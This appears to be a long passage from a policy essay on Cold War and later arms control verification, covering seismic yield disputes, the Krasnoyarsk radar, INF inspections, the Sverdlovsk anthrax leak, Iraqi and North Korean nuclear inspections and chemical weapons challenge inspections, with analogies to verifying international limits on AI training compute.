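In a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, pointed out that nearly three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested that the United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and add two that it could use only in the Kurils. He believed this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere. He also thought the automatic stations added so little that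 the United States could accept the Soviet offer of three or drop them. But he could not tell whether Khrushchev was bargaining, could not offer more for domestic reasons, or no longer wanted a treaty.

The treaty the three countries signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. It had no verification provisions because the parties assumed that national technical means would be enough. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the monitoring capability Washington had wanted in 1963, without the international network. The technical case against a full ban was therefore mostly wrong, but a correct assessment might not have saved the ban, because the Senate would probably not have given it the required two-thirds majority even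 with an agreed number of inspections.

### Did the Soviet Union exceed 150 kilotons?

In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists around the world can easily detect and recognise an explosion of that size, so verifying the treaty depended on estimating how big each one was. This is closer to the problem of verifying a limit on training, where a monitor may know that a data centre exists but not how much compute went into a model.

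Seismologists estimated yields from a formula they had fitted to tests in Nevada and the Sahara. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet test looks larger than a Nevada test of the same yield unless analysts correct for the difference. Seismologists had known this since the 1960s. In 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska.

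According to Van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the Air Force unit that ran the American monitoring network began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit in 1976, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the unit's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. This caution made false accusations more likely. During the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty.

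Officials also misused the margin of error. They described the American estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. That was possible, but a 300-kiloton test has only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. A 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five, but five such tests would all measure within the legal limit less than once in 2,000 tries, so a government could not rely on the error to hide repeated violations. A single reading above 150 kilotons also proved little, because half of all tests at exactly 150 would measure higher.

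The best check was to apply the same method to both countries' tests. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above 150 kilotons, and that roughly as many American tests did. It concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty. When members of Congress asked the head of the US arms control agency in 1988 why he still thought violations likely, he treated the lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violation, answering that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

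Combining independent methods could reduce the random part of the error. Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. Averaging does not reduce the error from a site's geology, which shifts every estimate for that site in the same direction. To remove that error, a monitor needs to know the true yield of at least one explosion there.

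The Reagan administration preferred to measure each large test at the test site, with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a second hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the wave's speed gave the yield, to within about 30% by the administration's estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismographs could be about as accurate once calibrated for the Soviet site. CORRTEX also could not measure hidden tests, because the host had to let foreigners drill beside the bomb beforehand.

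Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, argue that opponents of one promoted CORRTEX to use up time. The strongest support for their argument comes from Frank Gaffney, who opposed such a ban and had just left a senior post at the Pentagon. He wrote in 1988 that officials who hoped to slow further limits on testing regarded the system's limitations as virtues.

Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and proposed that each side measure an explosion at the other's test site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each government could then compare its distant readings with its own close-range measurement, so it no longer had to rely on its rival's figure for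 the yield.

According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismographs, which American officials had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons from far away, as planned. Nobody had cheated, and the CORRTEX readings were within the system's stated error. American officials said the test was clearly legal, though they had not made the same allowance for Soviet tests with similar readings. A White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988) said the two experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective.

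The two governments then completed new verification rules, and in September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, sixteen years after its signing. By then the Bush administration had dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The experiment was not solely responsible for these changes, because relations were improving anyway. Since 1986 the Soviet Union had let a private American group run seismic stations near its test site. The US government refused to publish the yield data from the Soviet half of the experiment, so outside scientists could not use them to check its earlier accusations.

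### The rules against concealment

Monitoring from outside a country works only if that country does not interfere with the instruments. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each party also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, or to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The wording was vague partly because neither government openly discussed its spy satellites.

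Under these rules, covering a missile silo to block the view was itself a breach, so a monitor no longer had to prove what was underneath. But the parties did not have to change their existing practices for building and overhauling weapons, so secrecy that was already routine could continue.

The longest dispute concerned telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The other side could listen in and work out how much weight the missile could carry, and so how many warheads it could hold or how large they could be. This mattered because the SALT II treaty of 1979 restricted new types of missile and defined them partly by changes in that weight. The treaty allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification.

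The SALT II treaty banned the encryption of missile-test data only when it impeded verification, and only the monitoring side knew when it did. From 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of encrypting data that the United States needed. Soviet officials denied it and asked which data were missing. The Americans would not say, because an answer would have revealed what their receivers could pick up. American secrecy therefore did more than Soviet secrecy to keep the dispute from being settled. The START I treaty of 1991 removed the need to ask by banning nearly all encryption of telemetry and requiring each side to hand over recordings of its test flights.

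### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The clearest violation that outside monitoring uncovered was a radar station. Article VI(b) of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, part of SALT I, allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward", as quoted in a State Department document. A radar deep inside the country could have helped guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned.

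In July 1983 an American satellite photographed such a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that it stood ten storeys high and had been under construction for several years. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Despite its size, the radar had escaped notice for years, though it was still far from finished when the Americans found it.

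Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. They chose this explanation because the treaty made an exception for space-tracking radars. A satellite could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not what its operators meant to do with it. In *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, Robert Gates of the CIA acknowledged that American intelligence analysts disagreed about how well the radar would suit missile defence. The US government nevertheless went from calling the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 to calling it a definite one in February 1985.

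Soviet documents show that officials in Moscow knew the explanation was weak. Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote on 24 December that year that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, because it faced inwards to cover missiles approaching from the north-east. His account suggests that it was an early-warning radar built where the treaty did not allow one, so Washington was right about the breach but may well have been wrong about the radar's purpose.

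The public denials continued for almost three more years. In April 1987 a defence magazine printed a picture of the site from a Swedish commercial supplier, so people without access to secret intelligence could see it. That November six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum titled *Considerations on Issues Relating to "Violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They proposed trading the American complaint about the site for Soviet complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and mentioned dismantling the equipment as a last resort. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would keep to the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Later that year it transferred the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

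On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports his claim that the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth. That claim is hard to reconcile with the memorandum he had signed two years earlier.

Six years and three months passed between the radar's detection and the Soviet admission. Better photographs would not have shortened that time by much, because the radar's location was never in dispute. Soviet leaders admitted the breach after they came to want further arms agreements more than they wanted the radar. Krasnoyarsk also shows the value of a rule based on visible facts. The United States could establish a breach from the radar's position and direction, but the exception for space tracking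 depended on the radar's purpose, which allowed the Soviet Union to claim that it was built to track objects in space.

### Joint technical work before a treaty

The test-ban talks had suffered because governments fixed their positions before scientists understood the measurements. The Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva created in 1976, started with the science. Its seismologists, from Western, communist and neutral countries, spent the next two decades working out how to exchange and analyse data. They ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

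Countries agreed on that treaty in 1996, and part of its monitoring network was already running. The network is designed to have 50 main seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 others that supply data on request. Richards and Zavales expect the 50 main stations alone to detect weaker events than planners in 1960 hoped to detect with 170 stations. In August 1997, a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site at first looked to some American officials like a secret nuclear test. Shared data from the network helped to locate it offshore, under the Kara Sea, and to identify it as an earthquake.

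Daley sees the group as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement, though he calls it an imperfect model because it took 20 years and could build on existing arms control institutions. The group also could not supply the political will, and the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force. Daley wants a faster version for AI, in which government agencies, developers, chip makers and independent scientists would repeatedly test what a monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

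### What AI data centres share with these cases

Outside monitoring worked best on large, fixed targets, such as missile silos and the Krasnoyarsk radar. It worked far less well on the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could be hidden in ordinary-looking laboratories. A site with 100,000 AI chips would be relatively easy to monitor from outside, as the silos were, but the 320 chips that could break the Scher draft's ban in 90 days would be hard to detect, like the laboratories.

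Training also lasts longer than a nuclear test. A large training run goes on for weeks or months, so monitors have a chance to notice it before the model is finished. Seismographs could detect a nuclear test only once it happened. They gave no warning in September 1961, when the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in testing with a huge series of explosions that it had obviously been preparing for some time.

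Seismologists learned to separate explosions from earthquakes because the two move the ground differently, but no one has shown an equally dependable difference between training and inference as seen from outside. Even a monitor who knew that a site was training a model would face a version of the yield dispute. If the monitor assumed H100s but the chips did twice as much arithmetic per watt, an estimate of training compute based on the site's power use would be half the true figure, and the same error would recur at every site with those chips. The two sides could correct this error by jointly measuring a training run of known size, but they would have to repeat the experiment for each new generation of chips.

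Proposed ways of hiding a training run, such as splitting it among many small sites, should be studied as decoupling eventually was. Engineers would have to establish how large a run a cheat could hide this way, how much it would cost, and what other traces it would leave.

No agreement yet forbids states from hiding AI data centres or interfering with the satellites used to find them. The United States and China could adopt such rules without letting inspectors into a building. A ban on hiding cooling equipment or power lines would closely resemble the SALT rule against concealment. A ban on encryption would not work, because data centres encrypt their traffic to protect customers. An exception for existing practices, like the one in SALT I, would cover almost everything that happens inside them.

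## Inspections on the ground, from the INF Treaty to Iraq and North Korea

For more than thirty years the United States asked the Soviet Union to admit arms inspectors, and the Soviet Union almost always refused. It accepted them in the INF Treaty of December 1987, in which the two countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 1988 two dozen Americans moved in beside a Soviet missile factory, with the right to watch its gates for up to thirteen years.

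### Why Moscow let the inspectors in

Before the INF Treaty, a smaller agreement, the Stockholm Document of September 1986, required the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 European countries to announce large military exercises and admit four-person inspection teams on request, with no right of refusal. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, governments carried out only five of these inspections in 1987.

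Soviet records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, suggest that the reasons for going further were mainly political. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an ally of Mikhail Gorbachev, argued that only a major new offer would get an agreement out of Ronald Reagan before his term ended, and that it would also soften European anger at the Soviet Union's return to nuclear testing. The next day the Politburo stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for deals on long-range missiles and missile defence. The armed forces had their own reason to agree, because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets very quickly. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* (Savranskaya and Blanton) describes the treaty as all that Moscow could salvage from a much larger plan to abolish nuclear weapons.

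In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place. To their surprise, Moscow accepted, and in April Gorbachev offered more than they were prepared for. Washington had been able to demand access everywhere as long as Moscow was sure to refuse. Now that American agencies and arms manufacturers had to imagine Soviet officers in their own buildings, the United States scaled back its proposal. The final treaty limited inspections to sites on an agreed list. The risk Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, evidently worried the United States too, although it was the more open country.

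### Counting the missiles

The two governments began by exchanging lists of their missiles and launchers, with the location and dimensions of each. Over 60 days in the summer of 1988, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections to check the Soviet list, and Soviet teams carried out 31 to check the American one. The teams counted 7,681 items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They also measured randomly chosen missiles so that later teams could recognise each type by its size.

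Short-notice visits followed. A team flew to an agreed airport and had up to 24 hours to name the site it wanted to see. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then ten. Inspectors also watched the destruction of the missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, and confirmed the closure of the bases. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives these totals for the first six years:

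| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline count | 117 | 34 |
| Destruction of missiles | 137 | 109 |
| Closure of sites | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice visits | 105 | 105 |
| Monitoring at factory gates | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

The agency counts three more baseline inspections on each side than the Federation does. Both sides used every short-notice visit the treaty allowed. A government that had kept missiles at a listed site would have had to fool inspectors who might return on any day for years.

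The inspectors had no right to visit unlisted sites. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it held SS-23s, a type of missile the Soviet Union had just finished destroying under the treaty. Moscow said it had handed the missiles over before the treaty was signed. The Soviet list left them out, so the inspectors had no reason to visit the bases that held them, though they had visited others in East Germany.

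### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

The hardest technical problem was telling apart two missiles that looked alike. The treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. Both travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight, and their first stages were nearly the same. The Soviet Union wanted to keep assembling SS-25s at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals where it had also built SS-20s. Inspectors could easily have missed an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

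At Votkinsk, up to 30 American inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but they could not enter the plant. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how they weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, then pulled it through an X-ray machine called CargoScan. The machine measured the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on the banned SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the permitted SS-25. That 20-centimetre difference was enough to tell the two apart, and the inspectors learned little else about the missile. The Federation credits Soviet negotiators with proposing sensors of this kind, whereas Coe and Vaynman credit the Americans.

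The inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure), eight random openings would have had a 10% chance of finding a single hidden SS-20, but a 67% chance of finding at least one if ten were hidden. A government rebuilding a missile force would have needed many more than one, so even eight openings a year were a serious obstacle.

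At the bases, inspectors counted warheads without seeing them by measuring the neutrons that nuclear warheads give off, which pass through a missile's canister. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured both types at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. A canister passed if its reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark. Otherwise, the host had to open it. If the warheads were alike, an SS-20 would have given about three times the SS-25 reading, so the 50% tolerance allowed for measurement error without letting three warheads pass for one. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened regardless of its reading, in case someone had found a way to fool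 the detector.

The arrangements at the factory nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials objected to CargoScan, including its X-ray safety procedures, and did not accept that it was ready for use. The Federation of American Scientists reports that on 9 March the Soviets took three missiles out of the American compound without letting the inspectors scan them. The inspectors photographed the first railcar and had its canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker then protested to his Soviet counterpart, in what the Los Angeles Times (1990) thought was the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both sides spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and by the end of the month the machine was scanning missiles.

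The dispute ended quickly because neither government wanted to lose the treaty. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies each party's commitment to arms control as the main factor in resolving such disputes. Technical fixes work best when both sides want to avoid a quarrel. The INF inspections ended in 2001, years before the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile.

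Counting would work well for AI chips, which are physical objects that can have serial numbers. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips at one site but has moved 320 of them elsewhere, enough to break the Scher draft's ban in 90 days. Inspectors who picked about 930 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Gate monitoring would also suit a chip factory, because chips have to leave it as freight. It would be of little use at a data centre, because a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which the operator can carry out on a pocket-sized drive or send over the network.

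The neutron test has no such counterpart, because the same chips do both training and inference. An AI agreement could still copy how the two sides used the test. They chose one narrow question, measured known examples together, let each side keep the data and agreed in advance what would happen after a doubtful reading.

### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

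In April 1979 people in the city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, a disease that livestock often carry and that armies had developed as a weapon. An accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, caused the outbreak, which killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter on a vent serving the anthrax production plant, and that spores drifted over the city.

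When the American embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It supported the story with a medical journal article by two prominent physicians and a report that two people had been prosecuted for selling meat from sick animals. It also kept foreign investigators out of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities had seized doctors' records, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*.

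American intelligence agencies did not believe it. They looked again at satellite pictures and intercepts from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. But people kept dying for nearly two months, and doctors thought inhaled anthrax killed within days. So the agencies supposed that some victims had inhaled spores and others had later eaten infected meat.

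Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, came to doubt the American case, with some reason. The sources were mostly second-hand, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The American government was also accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigation discredited. Meselson met the Soviet physicians in Moscow in 1986 and arranged for them to speak in three American cities in April 1988, to audiences of more than 200 doctors, scientists and arms control specialists.

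The visitors brought autopsy photographs and detailed case numbers. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) describes their account as "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. In an editorial in the same issue, the Federation of American Scientists called the evidence for the American charges about Sverdlovsk and yellow rain "largely discredited". Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

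Much of what the physicians reported was probably true, which made the false part hard to find. Animals south of the city had died of anthrax, and contaminated meat had been found in victims' refrigerators. But the physicians dated the first animal cases to late March, before anyone fell ill, which suggested that the disease had passed from livestock to people. Investigators later reconstructed the dates and concluded that people and animals had been exposed at almost the same time.

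In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, admitted that the military had caused the deaths. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that June and again in August 1993. Russian doctors showed them tissue from between the victims' lungs with damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The team also mapped where the victims had been, and *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died further along the same line. Long-overlooked experiments from the 1950s showed that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, so the late deaths could be explained without infected meat.

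Two visits had settled a question that had been open for 13 years. Both sides had been partly mistaken. The intelligence agencies were right about the leak, but they didn't need a second wave of deaths from infected meat to explain the facts. Meselson's scientific standards were reasonable, but he applied them to evidence that the suspect had selected. Investigators who cannot choose which records they see should give little weight to agreement among those records.

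### Staged visits and their collapse

After a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, the American and British governments privately pressed Gorbachev for access. In January 1991 their experts visited four institutes that supposedly worked on vaccines and treatments. Ken Alibek, the programme's deputy director, helped prepare the sites and later defected. He said the hosts had removed incriminating material and planned speeches and long meals to use up the visitors' time.

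The staging failed because the hosts could not disguise the buildings. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the visitors saw a chamber for testing germs as airborne clouds and another with walls reinforced to withstand explosions. As Newsweek reported, this equipment did not fit a centre for preventing disease. On 6 February President Bush told Congress, in a report that Meselson quotes, that the Soviet Union "continues to be in violation" of the convention. But the visit confirmed an existing suspicion, and without the defector the visitors would hardly have known which institutes to ask for or what to look for.

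Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to non-military sites in Russia with "unlimited access" (Los Angeles Times, 1992), including samples, interviews and recordings. Distrust remained, and the Spectator (1993) reported evidence that the deceit was continuing in the new Russia.

Few visits took place. A British minister told Parliament that experts had seen five sites since November 1992 (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 April 1994 vol 241 c19W*, 1994). Another minister later listed four visits, all in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 April 1999 vol 330 c258W*, 1999). On either count, the visits stopped after January 1994. The next step was to be access to military laboratories, with American and British sites opened to Russian teams in return. The three governments could not agree on terms, and Western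 inspectors never got into the main Russian military laboratories, including the one in Sverdlovsk. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, the general who had presented the 1992 agreement to the press, told an interviewer that professionals laughed at the story of a military accident there. He claimed that sabotage meant to compromise the institute had scored highest in his own computer analysis.

An attempt to give the convention itself an inspection system also failed. Negotiators worked on it from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the draft would not improve compliance and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, note that few governments had expected the United States to reject the whole negotiation as well as the text.

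The equipment in a data centre, like that in these laboratories, has both permitted and banned uses, and a host with time to prepare would show inspectors only the permitted ones. Inspectors could still notice a mismatch between a building and its stated purpose, such as a network linking thousands of chips more tightly than the declared work would need. But a finished training run leaves nothing in the building comparable to the evidence at Sverdlovsk, which survived in preserved tissue and in the places where people had fallen ill. If nobody made a trustworthy record while the chips were running, inspectors who arrived 13 years later, or even 13 days later, might find only a data centre doing ordinary work.

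### The buildings next door in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors had more powers than anyone had under the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check it. As in a bank audit, the inspectors compare the declared stock with what they can measure, taking account of what has come in and gone out.

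Iraq was a member of the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors came about twice a year to its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They counted the reactor fuel and correctly found that none was missing. But Iraqi scientists were using other buildings at the centre, which the inspectors did not visit, to develop ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, and they were building larger plants elsewhere. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never forced one on an unwilling government, and it had no intelligence of its own about where to look.

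After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, acting on an intelligence tip, a team photographed lorries carrying huge equipment out of a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment came from calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used them in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient. Western analysts had been watching for more modern methods, so Iraq had been able to build a large programme using calutrons.

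Both mistakes could recur with AI. Inspectors could check every declared chip and miss an undeclared data hall a few hundred metres away. A government that badly wants a banned model may also be willing to pay three times the normal price to train it on older chips, or on chips that spend much of their time waiting for data. A monitor who looks only for efficient training clusters may miss such a site.

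### Plutonium with the wrong age

North Korea gave the IAEA its first full declaration in May 1992. The country said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel just once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far less than a bomb requires. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant in Yongbyon with cloths and sampled waste and the declared plutonium. Laboratories then analysed particles too small to see.

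The analysis relied on a natural clock. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium-241, in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium and sets the clock back to zero. After t years, the share of the original plutonium-241 that has become americium is

1 − 2^(−t/14.3),

which comes to 4.7% after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all of it should have had the same age. The samples instead pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also differed in composition from the plutonium the government had shown, so some of it was missing from the declaration. The samples could not reveal how much. That might have been a few grams or enough for a bomb or two.

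American satellite pictures showed two sites near the plant that looked like stores for nuclear waste. The North Koreans had buried and landscaped one of them. Waste there could have shown how much plutonium they had made. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea called them military sites unconnected with its nuclear work, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. It later suspended that decision but did not open the sites. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its main reactor without letting inspectors take the samples they needed, which destroyed much of the remaining evidence of how the reactor had been used. In October an agreement with the United States froze the reactor and put off the question of the missing plutonium for years.

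The detection worked because the host could not change how fast plutonium decays and probably did not realise how much a few particles would reveal. Chips have no comparable natural clock. They wear slightly with use, but nobody has shown how to reconstruct past training runs from that wear. A tamper-evident record, which reveals any later alteration, could partly replace the clock, but someone would have to install the recording mechanism before the run began, and a host who knew about it could plan around it. The North Korean case also resembles Krasnoyarsk. Good evidence exposed a false declaration within months but did not produce access or compliance.

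### A wider view of the whole country

The two cases changed what the IAEA asks for. Iraq's declaration had been correct about the material it listed but incomplete, and in North Korea inspectors had learned more from a few swabs than from the official accounts. In 1993 the agency started a programme to strengthen its methods, which led in May 1997 to a model text called the Additional Protocol. More than 140 countries have since brought a protocol based on it into force.

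A country under the protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. These declarations give inspectors more to compare. For example, a country that makes centrifuge parts but declares no centrifuges will have to explain why.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can normally visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting, which would have covered the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha. They can take swabs at the site, and can ask for access elsewhere in the country to resolve a question about the declaration. Complementary access is routine, so a request for it need not start a crisis, whereas a special inspection comes close to a public accusation, and North Korea treated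 it as one.

The protocol does not let inspectors go anywhere at will, and countries can decline to join it. Iran applied it voluntarily for two periods and stopped both times when relations with the West broke down. North Korea never accepted it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its proposals for AI on the nuclear system. An international agency would check national rules on large training runs, and only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips. Data-centre audits would compare the chips and workloads on site with regular usage reports. Belfield points out that the AI supply chain is in one way easier to control, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive items that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

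The broad declarations would transfer most easily, because a data centre also depends on a chain of purchases, from chips and network switches to transformers. Nuclear material is a poor comparison for monitoring how chips are used. The IAEA can usually reassure itself by establishing that a country's plutonium is still where it should be, but a chip can train a banned model without ever leaving its declared rack, then go back to permitted work unchanged.

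### Inspections that anyone can demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the strongest right to visit an undeclared site. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope.

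The convention balances this with managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain banned chemicals or related substances. If it does not want to open every room, it can let inspectors choose a certain number at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns about anything it keeps hidden.

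The host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors reach the country, and then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the site. If the two sides disagree about the site's boundary, the host can keep inspectors outside for another 72 hours, for a total of 108 hours after their arrival. Meanwhile, the host has to record vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors at the boundary can watch the exits.

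The chemical weapons inspectorate has visited declared industrial plants thousands of times, but no government has asked for a challenge inspection. One likely reason is the delay before inspectors arrive, which gives a violator time to clean the site. If a government is 70% sure that a site is breaking the rules, and an inspection after several days of cleaning would still detect 40% of violations, the government has only a 28% chance of proving its case. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability of a violation falls only to 58%, so the government still has good reason for suspicion but has lost the public argument.

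Demanding an inspection is also politically risky. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Governments can usually ask questions in private instead. Even when inspectors in Syria found traces of undeclared chemicals from 2014 onward, governments relied on repeated consultations and special missions. The United States also weakened the right to demand inspections, which it had helped negotiate, with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

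It is hard to say how much an unused right to request an inspection deters violations. A government planning a secret chemical plant has to consider that someone might invoke the right, but each year without a request makes a future one seem less likely and more hostile. The short-notice visits under the INF Treaty avoided this problem because each side had a yearly quota and used it in full, so a visit implied no accusation. Under an AI agreement, each party could have a few visits a year to places of its choice and be expected to use them all.

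An operator would need a convoy of lorries to empty a hall of 100,000 chips during a 108-hour delay. But the 320 chips that could break the Scher draft's ban fit into about 40 servers, which a few people could move in a night, perhaps before the inspectors reached the gate. The operator could also leave every chip in place, stop a banned run and delete its files within minutes. A challenge inspection under the chemical weapons rules could therefore expose a large undeclared data centre, but would be much less likely to catch a banned training run.

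Managed access is harder to copy in data centres. A chemical plant can log off its computers because inspectors are looking for chemicals, which they can sample without exposing the plant's business. In a data centre, the evidence of a violation and the operator's most valuable secrets are on the same machines. INF inspectors faced a similar problem with a sealed missile and solved it by measuring from outside the canister, but nobody yet has an equally reliable measurement for AI chips.

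## Disinformation and covert influence against arms control

Even sound inspections can fail to change anything if governments and voters do not believe the findings. Soviet and Russian officials have tried to weaken that belief in several arms disputes since the 1970s. They attacked the inspectors, flooded the public with rival accounts of the same event, answered accusations with counter-accusations, and tried to turn foreign voters against their governments' plans. There is plenty of evidence that these campaigns took place, but much less about whether they changed decisions.

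### Protests against the neutron bomb

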